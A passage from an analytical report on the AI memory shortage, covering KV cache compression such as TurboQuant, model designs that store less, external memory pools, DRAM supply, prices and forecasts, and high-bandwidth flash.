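With a 4-bit cache, that share rose to 67.7%, the wait fell to 0.89 seconds, and total output rose by 63%. Both runs used the same accelerators with the same bandwidth, so the longer wait came from a lack of capacity. AMD chose a test that favours compression, but agents that repeatedly return to a long history create this kind of load.

### TurboQuant

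The 4-bit cache in that test used a modified form of TurboQuant, a Google method for quantization, or storing numbers with fewer bits. Quantizing a KV cache is difficult because a few numbers in each list are much larger than the rest. Three bits can represent only eight values. If those eight have to cover the largest numbers, they are too far apart to distinguish the small ones.

TurboQuant first applies a random rotation, which mixes the numbers so that none is much larger than the rest. This makes their distribution predictable, so one table of values prepared in advance works for all of them. An extra bit per number records the sign of the remaining error, to correct a bias that would otherwise distort the model's estimate of which earlier tokens matter.

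*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 7B, using a single Nvidia A100. One test hid a sentence in a document of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and asked the Llama model to find it. The model did as well with the cache at a quarter of its normal size as with the full cache. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, the same model averaged 50.06 with both the full 16-bit cache and a cache at 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 at 2.5 bits.

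Google's public announcement, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), went further. It reported a memory saving of "at least 6x" in the hidden-sentence tests and no loss of accuracy at 3 bits. These figures are hard to reconcile, because going from 16 bits to 3 saves a factor of only about 5.3, as *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) calculates. A sixfold saving leaves fewer than 2.7 bits per number, close to the setting at which the original paper found a small loss. Google also advertised an eightfold speedup, but this applies to one step of attention and compares 4-bit keys with 32-bit ones, although caches normally use 16 bits.

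The most useful independent test is *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat. They tested four models with between 30 billion and more than 200 billion weights on long documents, mathematics, science questions and programming.

| Cache format | Capacity compared with 16-bit | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | 2 times | negligible |
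| TurboQuant, 4-bit | up to 3.4 times | 1 to 4 points lower on most tests |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | up to about 3.7 times | up to about 20 points lower on hard mathematics and programming |

With one of the models, the 3-bit version also did about 30% worse than the full cache at finding information in long texts, with most of the loss at 128,000 tokens or more. Google's results may have looked so much better because its tests used small models and mostly simpler tasks. TurboQuant also reduced total output to 66–80% of the uncompressed level, because the GPU had to convert the numbers back to 16 bits before using them. Kurtić and colleagues recommend the ordinary 8-bit format for most purposes.

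Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Chakrabarti and colleagues rewrote the code for AMD's chips and reached 88% of the output of an 8-bit cache in a test where memory was less scarce. They also dropped the error-correcting bit, which did not improve accuracy at 4 bits. TurboQuant is worth using when memory capacity is the limit, as in AMD's test with 100 conversations, but is otherwise likely to slow the system.

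Two groups dispute how much of the method is new. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, show that one version of TurboQuant is a special case of their 2022 method, EDEN, which was more accurate in every setup they tried. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, could not reproduce several of the published speed and search results with Google's code. On KV caches, their method, RaBitQ, performed about as well as TurboQuant at 3.5 bits and better at 2.5. Both groups are defending their own earlier work, but neither disputes that caches can be compressed. If anything, the better methods make a saving of about fourfold more plausible.

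It is unclear how widely Google uses TurboQuant. TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain* reported that the company had not published a plan to use it in products. Nikhil Cherian's talk in September listed it among Google's answers to the memory shortage, but the programme note names no service that runs it.

In the million-token example, a 3.4-fold reduction would shrink the cache from 328 to about 96 gigabytes. A TPU 8i could then hold the weights and at most two such conversations.

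### Models that store less

Developers can also design a model to keep a smaller cache, as DeepSeek did with latent attention. Other models limit the number of layers whose caches grow with the text.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B, 30 of the 40 attention layers use linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token, so only the other ten have a growing cache. Half of the attention layers in OpenAI's GPT-OSS use a sliding window, so they look back only a limited distance. If only a quarter of the layers in the worked example had a growing cache, a million tokens would take 82 gigabytes instead of 328 at the same numerical precision.

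A fixed summary cannot preserve every detail of a long text, which is presumably why these models keep some full attention layers. An operator also cannot simply convert a finished model to this design, because the developer has to train it that way. But the memory saving combines well with quantization. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that compressing the cache degraded Qwen3.5 less than MiniMax M2.5, which uses full attention throughout, because compression affected only ten of Qwen3.5's layers.

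These designs make it less reliable to forecast memory needs by multiplying today's cache per token by the length of future conversations. That calculation assumes the architecture stays the same, and developers have good reason to change it when memory is expensive.

### Memory outside the accelerator

A cache may sit idle for several seconds while an agent waits for a search or a program to finish, or for minutes until a person replies. Nvidia's software can move the idle cache out of HBM to the LPDDR beside the Vera processor, or to a storage system shared by many servers, and bring it back before the model uses it again. The shared storage omits the usual protection against data loss because the system can recompute a lost cache.

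Operators can combine this with compression. In *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026) moved a 4-bit cache from an AMD accelerator to the server's main memory and back without changing any bits.

Astera Labs, which sells chips for attaching extra memory, says customers are reconsidering how much HBM to place beside an accelerator now that external memory can hold KV caches. Wang and Chen (2026) reported this in *Astera says customers are rethinking HBM needs for AI accelerators* on 16 September, during the summit. Astera gains if customers choose less HBM and more external memory, so their orders would be better evidence than its statement. Still, Nvidia's decision to keep Rubin at 288 gigabytes is consistent with Astera's account, and Nvidia sells complete systems that include HBM.

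Marvell proposes a larger shared memory pool, connected by light instead of copper wires. It argues that keeping every cache in HBM costs too much, while solid-state drives respond too slowly for conversations in progress. Its memory appliance is to offer 32 terabytes that many accelerators can share, enough to hold 97 caches of a million tokens each in the worked example. Lazovsky said the aim is to let customers add capacity and bandwidth separately, without buying more processors (张, in *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！Marvell：铜连接、内存瓶颈成下一阶段算力扩张关键*).

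Penguin Solutions, a computer systems maker, has a first product based on Marvell's technology. *Memory bottlenecks in AI* (Anthony, 2026) describes a box with 16 terabytes of HBM and DDR5 that can stand tens of metres from the GPUs. Preet Virk of Marvell said that more than 80% of the traffic between closely linked accelerators is memory transactions, and that a shared memory pool would avoid much of this traffic.

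Marvell expects two to three times as many tokens from the same space and power, but StorageReview's *Marvell Bravera SC6 Doubles Gen5 Speeds* presents this as a projection that depends on the system and workload. An obstacle to that gain, according to Futurum Group's *Marvell Scales AI Memory to 48TB Behind a Single CXL Switch*, is that Nvidia keeps KV caches within its own closely connected memory and its racks leave little room for other companies' products.

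Distance also limits what a pool can do. During decode, reading the 100,000-token cache for each new token takes 1.7 milliseconds from a Rubin's HBM. Over a link of 1.8 terabytes a second it takes 18 milliseconds, which would limit that user to about 55 tokens a second even if nobody else was using the link. External memory therefore suits conversations that are waiting, but it is a poor substitute for HBM in those that are running. High-bandwidth flash is meant to put a large memory much closer to the processor.

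### Google's reuse of old DDR4

Google is also recovering DDR4, the previous generation of ordinary server memory, from retired servers and installing it in new AI servers. Cherian described the practice at SEMICON Taiwan. XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026) reports that Google connects the old modules through a special interface but has not disclosed their capacity, speed or use. There is no evidence that they replace HBM, and Google has said that recovered memory alone cannot meet its demand.

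Meta has published figures for a similar system, Vistara, in which each server combines 768 gigabytes of new DDR5 with 256 gigabytes of old DDR4. The DDR4 connects through Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard for adding memory to a server. It delivers 76 gigabytes a second, compared with 614 for the DDR5, and takes about twice as long to respond. The operating system therefore keeps frequently used data in the DDR5 and moves the rest to the DDR4. For one machine-learning service, Meta needed 25% fewer servers and raised output by 12%.

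That service was not storing KV caches, so its result does not directly apply to them. At 76 gigabytes a second, the 33-gigabyte cache would take about 0.4 seconds to reload, which is faster than recomputing it but far too slow to repeat for every token. Old DDR4 could plausibly hold the caches of idle conversations, and reusing it means Google has to buy less memory during a shortage. Will Chu of Marvell said some of the demand for the company's CXL products also comes from customers who want to put old memory in new servers.

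### Whether cheaper context leads to longer context

One objection to all these methods is that users will fill whatever memory the methods free, which economists call a rebound effect. When Google announced TurboQuant in March 2026, investors seem to have expected demand for memory to fall instead. Samsung's shares fell 4.8% and SK hynix's 5.9%, according to press reports that Ben-Basat and colleagues cite. The same coverage included the counterargument that cheaper AI might increase total demand.

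Demand for memory has kept growing. Elmeleegy wrote in November that supply was still tightening and prices rising, and that some agents process up to three million tokens in a single task. An agent sends its history back to the model at each step, so that total may count the same tokens several times, and the cache may never hold three million at once. Lazovsky said that the need for KV cache had grown about tenfold in nine months. At that rate, growth would cancel a 3.4-fold saving in about five months and a sixfold saving in seven.

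But Lazovsky sells memory systems and gave no data for the figure. He also attributed the growth to models that reason at greater length, not to cheaper memory. Rapid growth would make any saving temporary, but supporting the rebound argument would take evidence that the saving itself caused people to use more.

Engineers' descriptions of these savings offer some support. Kübler and colleagues say a cache half the size could let the same hardware serve more users or accept longer texts. AMD used its smaller cache to keep more conversations in memory rather than to remove memory from the machine. Operators with users waiting will probably do the same. Serving more users on the same hardware is a kind of rebound, but it also means less memory per user.

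Rubin is the best evidence against the stronger claim that savings never reduce the need for memory. In a test that replays recorded programming sessions, NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the previous generation, with the same HBM capacity per GPU. That figure is for one fairly fast speed, and doubled bandwidth and other changes contributed to it. Even so, a given amount of work can clearly need less memory. Whether the industry then buys less memory depends on how much more work people give to AI, which none of these tests measured.

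Besides price, accuracy limits how much context is useful. In the tests by Kurtić and colleagues, even with an uncompressed cache, Llama 3.3 70B scored below 10% at finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the longest it accepts. Newer models do better, but users have little reason to pay for context that a model cannot use reliably.

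## Why memory is in short supply, and whether relief must wait until 2028

A product is in shortage when, at current prices, buyers want more of it than manufacturers can make. Memory makers sell much of their output under contracts that limit how fast prices can rise, so prices don't quickly drive away enough buyers to end the shortage. Instead, the makers divide what they have among their customers. In November, Kota Nosaka, who runs Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they had asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). The true gap is probably smaller, since buyers who expect to receive half of an order have good reason to order more than they need.

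Doubling the output of every memory factory would probably end the shortage, but it would not make any accelerator's memory larger or faster.

Tan did not argue fully for the forecast, but the usual case for it has five parts. AI companies keep needing more memory. HBM uses far more silicon than ordinary DRAM. Only three companies make nearly all of the world's DRAM, new factories take years to build, and customers have already reserved much of the companies' future output. The claims about supply are easier to check than the claim about demand.

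### Demand from AI companies

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It projected that DRAM and flash would take up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, these percentages imply they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would account for $93 of that in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. This probably can't continue for long, because a cloud company needs processors and buildings to go with its memory. At some price it will buy less memory or find ways to use less.

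Actual sales also grew more in price than in quantity. The research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown by only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. TrendForce expects server memory prices to rise more than sixfold between mid-2025 and the end of 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *After the DC Summit, 'RAMageddon' Takes Center Stage*), which is in line with the "five to seven times" that Tan mentioned at the summit.

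Most of the extra demand comes from data centres. The bank Jefferies estimates that servers now account for 60% to 70% of memory demand, up from around 30% before the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*). An AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one, in addition to its HBM. OpenAI, one of a few very large customers, signed agreements with Samsung and SK hynix in 2025 with a target of 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month.

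In *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026), Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products, gave two reasons for the sudden surge in demand. Cheaper tokens led people to use AI more, and companies that had invested in accelerators found that they had neglected the ordinary servers around them. The second reason suggests that some of the demand is a one-time catch-up. Vaidyanathan also said that nobody could have predicted the surge when models change every three months. That pace is also a reason to distrust confident forecasts for 2028.

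### How much silicon HBM uses

Memory makers build chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and each factory can process only a limited number a month. At Hot Chips in August, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. The ratio grows with each generation, and Sreeramaneni said it was "definitely not getting better".

The extra area makes HBM faster. Memory chips divide their cells into banks, which can work at the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, an HBM4 chip has 256 banks and a DDR5 chip has 32. An HBM chip also needs wider data paths, more power wiring and vertical connections through the silicon to the other layers of the stack. One HBM3E chip can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 chip. An accelerator package with two GPUs contains about eight times as much memory silicon as GPU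 silicon.

Suppose the industry makes only DDR5 and then moves a share *s* of its wafers to HBM, which needs *r* times the area per bit. Total output, as a fraction of what it was, becomes

$$1 - s\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

When HBM takes three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits, moving a tenth of the wafers from DDR5 to HBM leaves 93.3% of the original bits. Out of 100 units of DDR5, the industry gives up 10 and gets 3.3 units of HBM. Buyers of ordinary DRAM lose the full 10%, and the industry would need 10% more wafers to restore their supply. If HBM took four times as many wafers, total output would fall to 92.5%.

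The loss is larger if some wafers already go to HBM. If a fifth do, moving another tenth of all wafers to HBM cuts total bits by 7.7% and ordinary DRAM bits by 12.5%. These figures leave out stacks that fail during assembly, which waste more silicon.

A drop in supply of about 7% would push prices to several times their old level only if buyers barely reacted to price. In fact, the industry's total output grew slightly over the past year. HBM made the shortage worse mainly because it used wafers while demand for other DRAM was also rising.

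It is also less clear now that makers earn more by switching to HBM. Tom's Hardware puts the price of HBM at about five times that of DDR5 per bit, which would make a wafer of HBM worth about 1.7 times as much as a wafer of DDR5. But this may be out of date because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive. On Micron's earnings call of 30 September, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that steep increases in HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the gap between HBM's profit margin and that of ordinary DRAM, according to 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, which implies that HBM currently has the lower margin.

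Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, also support this. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market on 27 November, or about $3.77 a gigabit, while TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit in 2027. The comparison is rough because large customers probably pay much less than the spot price for DDR5. Still, makers now have a less obvious reason to keep moving wafers to HBM, apart from the orders they have already accepted and the importance of the customers who placed them.

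### Three suppliers

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all DRAM, so a buyer that cannot get enough from them has few alternatives. The Chinese company CXMT could become a fourth large supplier. Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026) attributes a drop in the three companies' shares on 13 October to CXMT's progress on a new chip design. However, IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) cautions that technology restrictions will continue to limit which manufacturing processes Chinese makers can use.

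IDC, a market research firm, also argues that supply is "being managed" and is not simply at its limit. It says the large makers are deliberately cautious after earlier crashes, favouring HBM and advanced chips over older products and letting prices reflect scarcity. If IDC is right, the makers could relieve part of the shortage sooner than they have chosen to.

SK hynix's accounts are consistent with this. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports a third-quarter operating profit for the company of 83.3 trillion won, or about $62 billion. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a minimum that is less than half of that quarter's profit.

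Micron's spending is harder to reconcile with a policy of restraint. In December 2025 it planned to invest about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to MarketBeat (2025). By March it had raised the plan to more than $25 billion, above the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). Micron now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, and more in the second half. Most of the increase is for buildings, which will not produce memory for some time.

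The industry's concentration has also led to a lawsuit over alleged price-fixing. Saleem (2026) suggests in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* that slow expansion strengthens the plaintiffs' case. But this is weak evidence of collusion, because each company has its own reasons to fear overbuilding.

### When new factories will open

A company cannot get more HBM within a few months just by spending more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that chips need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where factories process wafers, and that these take years to build. Micron blamed slow supply growth on construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers, according to a summary of its June earnings call by the trading platform moomoo. Micron also said that each new manufacturing process increases bits per wafer by less than earlier ones did.

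The known dates are spread over many years.

| Site | Company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Micron | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Hiroshima | Micron | equipment arrives in the second half of 2028 |
| New York | Micron | production starts to grow in 2030 |
| Indiana | SK hynix | opens in 2028, mass production in 2029 |
| Yongin | SK hynix | schedule for the whole site brought forward by 12 years |
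| Gwangju and Jeolla | Samsung and SK hynix | fully running after about a decade of work |

Idaho is the only one of these with a firm date before 2028. It will add little supply at first, because processing a wafer takes months and a new factory starts at a small fraction of its eventual output. Hiroshima can hardly contribute before 2029. The Indiana plant will package HBM but won't add wafers.

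Roytburg says more generally that new factories from Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and the flash maker Kioxia will reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Micron's executives also expect little relief before 2028, according to Liang (2026), in *Micron*. The factory dates support the first half of Tan's forecast, that new plants will bring little relief before 2028, but they do not show that supply will be sufficient that year. In June, Mehrotra expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but had no "line of sight" to when it would catch up with demand, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*.

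SK hynix's plans could also slip. At the end of June it announced spending of 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, on three South Korean sites over the coming decades, and warned that speeding up construction at Yongin would still not meet demand for AI memory (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Two weeks later, TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026) reported Bank of America's estimate that the company may add only a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028. The bank's analysis also casts doubt on the South Korean president's goal of doubling the country's memory capacity by 2030.

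Even without new buildings, memory makers can fit more bits on each wafer and add machines to existing halls, so output will keep growing in 2027. Whether relief must wait until 2028 depends on whether this growth keeps up with demand.

### Who gets the memory

Customers have already reserved much of the memory that factories will make over the next few years. According to 鲍, they have committed to more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027. Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements, some running until 2031, with about $150 billion still to be paid. Customers must pay whether or not they take the memory, and have backed these commitments with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Ganglani reports that SK hynix has committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. In *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, Kwon (2026) reports that SK hynix considers its DRAM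 and HBM practically sold out until 2029, including deals still under negotiation.

These contracts determine who gets memory, but they don't reduce how much factories make. They can turn a mild shortage across the market into a severe one for buyers without a contract. Suppose makers produce 100 units, buyers want 120, and customers with contracts receive the full 75 they want. The remaining buyers want 45 units but have to share 25, so they get only 56% of what they want, while buyers overall get 83%.

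Something like this appears to be happening. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that long-term agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027, citing the head of Team Group, which assembles memory modules. A month later, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. The cuts most likely apply to module makers and other buyers without long-term contracts, since TrendForce says shipments are still growing, which rules out a cut of that size in total output.

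The shortage's effects are most visible in phones and PCs. Tom's Hardware found that a common 32-gigabyte set of DDR5 modules cost about $392 in August, up from between $110 and $140 a year earlier. HP said in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, compared with 15% to 18% a quarter before. Apple raised the price of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100, according to Parekh, and Roytburg reports increases of about 30% for entry-level 5G phones in India. In March, Jefferies forecast a 31% fall in smartphone shipments over the following 12 months, and the research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall more than 10% in 2026. When people decide not to buy a phone, or buy one with less memory, more memory is left for other buyers, which limits the shortage.

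### How long the shortage may last

Tan has since suggested a later date. TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever* reports that he told a Singapore conference in October that AI hardware would be in short supply for another two to three years, which TechRadar takes to mean memory. That would put relief between late 2028 and late 2029. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) and Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) report more optimistic forecasts from researchers.

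| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | June | shortage lasts beyond 2027 in key parts of the market | IDC |
| Micron | September | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | 鲍 |
| Lip-Bu Tan | October | two to three more years | TechRadar |
| SK hynix | October | shortage could last through 2030 | Ganglani |
| Samsung | October | shortage lasts through 2028 | Kwon |
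| Counterpoint | November | prices stabilise around mid-2027 | EconoTimes |
| TrendForce | November | prices level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028 | Yicai |

The memory makers predict the longest shortage. They know their orders and building plans better than anyone, but they also benefit from this forecast, because customers who fear years of shortage are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. Still, their record is better than this conflict of interest might suggest. According to IDC, many people in the industry expected some relief at the start of 2026, and it never came.

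Micron's forecast should extend only to about the beginning of September 2028. Mehrotra, as quoted by 鲍, refers to financial years, and Micron's 2026 financial year ended on 3 September. Supply could therefore improve somewhat in autumn 2028 without contradicting the forecast. Nosaka's more recent statement refers to 2027 and 2028 without specifying financial years.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as relief. TrendForce expects that in late 2027 prices will stop rising but customers will still receive less than they order. Even a 20% price cut would bring a phone maker little relief if a chip had risen to six times its old price, because it would still cost nearly five times as much as before.

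Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. If they rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth, as TrendForce expects, they will end the year at about four times their level at the end of 2025. For 2027, TrendForce forecast smaller increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, which would raise prices by 8% to 31% over the year.

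Even so, taking the middle of each range, the average price would be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026, because buyers paid much lower prices early in 2026. Tan could therefore be right that 2027 will be worse for a company's memory bill, even if prices hardly move that year. If relief means falling contract prices, TrendForce's forecast matches his date of 2028. TrendForce is much more optimistic than SK hynix about what happens afterwards.

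### The boom-and-bust objection

The memory industry has gone through booms and crashes for decades. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed these cycles since the 1980s, told Roytburg in May that the AI boom was the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude".

When prices are high, every memory maker builds factories at the same time. The factories take years to build, so prices stay high and the companies start even more. Then the factories open together, often after demand has slowed. By then most of the cost of a factory has been spent, so each company keeps producing as long as a chip sells for more than its materials and labour cost. Prices collapse and the companies stop building factories, which leads to the next shortage. Shih recalled talking to a memory executive about three years ago, during an unprofitable period, who was waiting for the right moment to start a factory.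 In hindsight, Shih said, the right moment would have been then.

This objection is consistent with Tan's date, because the factories that would bring relief in late 2027 or 2028 are the same ones that would cause the crash. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors who were already worried in July about such a crash. Shih expects prices to crash after the factories open, while SK hynix expects shortages to continue until 2030.

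IDC thinks the old cyclical pattern has broken, because each new AI service adds to a permanent level of demand. That is hard to verify during a boom, when demand looks permanent. Asked whether this was another cycle, Vaidyanathan was more cautious, saying that history suggested it was, but "we will know three years from now".

The contracts are the best evidence that this cycle differs from earlier ones. Customers who must pay for memory whether they need it or not cannot cancel as easily as before, and makers can match new factories to signed orders. But the $150 billion that customers still owe Micron is only about two and a half times the $61.5 billion in revenue it expects in the current quarter. Spread over several years, that guarantees far less annual revenue than Micron makes today. Deposits cover only about a fifth of the amount owed, and if many customers were in trouble at once,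 Micron might prefer renegotiating to suing them.

HBM could also make a crash worse. If HBM demand fell, makers could move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, which yields about three times as many bits per wafer. In the earlier example, returning the tenth of wafers that went to HBM would raise total output by 7% without any new factory. The switch would take time because the two products need different chips and assembly, but much less time than building a cleanroom. A fall in AI spending could therefore bring relief before 2028 by both reducing demand and increasing the supply of ordinary memory.

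### Prices, contracts and shares since October

DRAM prices kept rising through the autumn, though more slowly. In early October, TrendForce predicted that contract prices would rise by 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). On 1 December, its forecast for ordinary DRAM was unchanged, and it expected DRAM prices including HBM to rise by 15% to 20%.

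Slower price growth does not by itself show that supply has improved. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports TrendForce's explanation that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases and that phone and PC makers can hardly pay more. Both would slow the rise even if the shortage were worsening. Spot prices also slipped in late November, but the DDR5 chip lost only 0.71% from one trading session to the next, which is too little to mean much.

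DRAM revenue still rose 24.5% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $192.6 billion. SK hynix grew fastest of the three makers, while Samsung stayed first but lost market share, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Micron kept 87% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter that ended in early September (Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026)). North American cloud companies ordered additional server memory after agreeing on long-term contracts.

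Memory makers' share prices, however, fell. At the end of October, SK hynix was worth about half its mid-year peak, even after its shares rose 10.9% on the day it reported record profits. *Micron Falls 7% as a Weaker DRAM Outlook* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Micron's shares fell 33% in the month to 25 November. By then they were priced at about eight times the company's yearly earnings.

Such a low multiple suggests that investors do not expect these earnings to last, which fits Shih's account. But share prices depend on profits many years ahead, and these shares also fell because of threatened US tariffs on memory and wider doubts about AI spending. Their prices are therefore weak evidence of whether a customer can get memory in 2027. At the end of October, Samsung and SK hynix still expected the shortage to last for years despite their higher investment, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung,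 SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*.

Some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders of server DRAM, except for what they had committed to under long-term contracts. North American companies quickly took the memory they gave up, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. The shortage was evidently deep enough to absorb that loss of demand, but it is less certain that it could absorb another. TrendForce reported on 27 November that DRAM buying had slowed slightly while companies reviewed their plans for 2027 and 2028. The companies were worried that US policy might delay data centres and that Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Kim Yong-kwan of Samsung had already responded to such worries, saying that these smaller companies make up only about 8% of the market.

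The same kind of cuts were enough to turn the flash market. Chinese cloud companies had trouble getting GPUs, held large stocks and were slow to make money from AI, so they cut their orders of solid-state drives by more than North American customers added. Makers are also on course to produce 25% to 30% more flash in 2027. TrendForce lowered its forecast for fourth-quarter flash prices to a rise of 8% to 13%, and now expects a fall of up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. It expects prices to fall across all flash products from the second quarter.

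DRAM would not necessarily follow flash into a surplus, because it has fewer suppliers, slower growth in output and much stronger demand from North America. Still, TrendForce warned of a flash surplus less than two months after predicting that flash prices would rise 15% to 20%. New factories are unlikely to end the DRAM shortage before 2028, but a drop in orders like the one for flash could.

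## High-bandwidth flash as an answer to the lack of capacity

A stack of high-bandwidth flash (HBF) would hold up to 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a stack of HBM4, and a processor could read it about a hundred times as fast as it could read a solid-state drive. Nobody sells HBF yet, so every performance figure for it comes from a calculation or a simulation.

### How slow cells add up to high bandwidth

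Flash chips read data in whole pages, which hold 4,096 bytes in HBF. The chip senses the charge in all of a page's cells, then moves the data into a buffer. According to *Beyond Capacity* (2026), sensing takes between 1 and 30 microseconds, at least ten times as long as a read from DRAM. A plane, the section of a chip that reads one page at a time, therefore delivers only about 4 gigabytes a second, even with a read time of one microsecond.

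HBF makes up for this by reading from hundreds of planes at once. For a stack of D chips, or dies, with n planes each, a page size of S bytes and a read time of t, the highest possible bandwidth is

$$B = \frac{D \times n \times S}{t}$$

*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes 25 planes per die and a read time of one microsecond. A stack of 16 dies then has 400 planes, which together deliver 1.64 terabytes a second, about as much as a stack of HBM4.

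The data travels through vertical connections in the silicon to a base die at the bottom of the stack. The base die schedules the reads, corrects errors and passes the data to the accelerator. *HBF-EventLab* (Mei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 16 separate channels for this last step. The channels use UCIe, an open standard for connecting chips in the same package. Each independent group of flash cells has two page buffers, so the base die can send one page while the flash senses the next.

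Software has to spread the data evenly over the channels and request it early. At 1.6 terabytes a second and a one-microsecond delay, about 1.6 megabytes must be on the way at any moment, or some planes will be idle. This is fairly easy with a dense model, which uses all its weights in the same order for every token, but harder with a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses its experts only shortly before it needs them.

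Existing flash is not fast enough. Son and colleagues note that 16 dies of Samsung's Z-NAND deliver 87 gigabytes a second, and 16 dies of Kioxia's XL-Flash deliver 262. Even with 16 planes per die and a read time of three microseconds, the formula gives only 350 gigabytes a second. Smaller planes would be faster, and more of them would fit on a die, but each plane needs its own circuits, which take up space. Sandisk, the American flash maker that first proposed HBF, makes the circuits on a separate wafer and bonds it to the memory cells.

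### The specification and its backers

Sandisk and SK hynix published the first technical specification for high-bandwidth flash on 3 August 2026 through the Open Compute Project, which develops open standards for data-centre hardware. Sandisk (2026) names the two companies as the main contributors and says that Google and Tenstorrent, an AI chip company, joined during the work. Tom's Hardware lists three grades.

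| Grade | Dies per stack | Capacity | UCIe speed (billion transfers/s per connection) | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 GB | 8 | 0.384 TB/s |
| 2 | 16 | 512 GB | 16 | 1.536 TB/s |
| 3 | 16 | 512 GB | 32 | 3.072 TB/s |

Version 0.7 is a draft. In October, Ahn Hyun, who leads development at SK hynix, said the final version should follow in January 2027, as 권 (2026) reports in *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결"*. Ahn also said SK hynix is aiming for about ten times the capacity of HBM of the same generation but only half the bandwidth, a more modest target than the usual description of HBF as flash with the speed of HBM.

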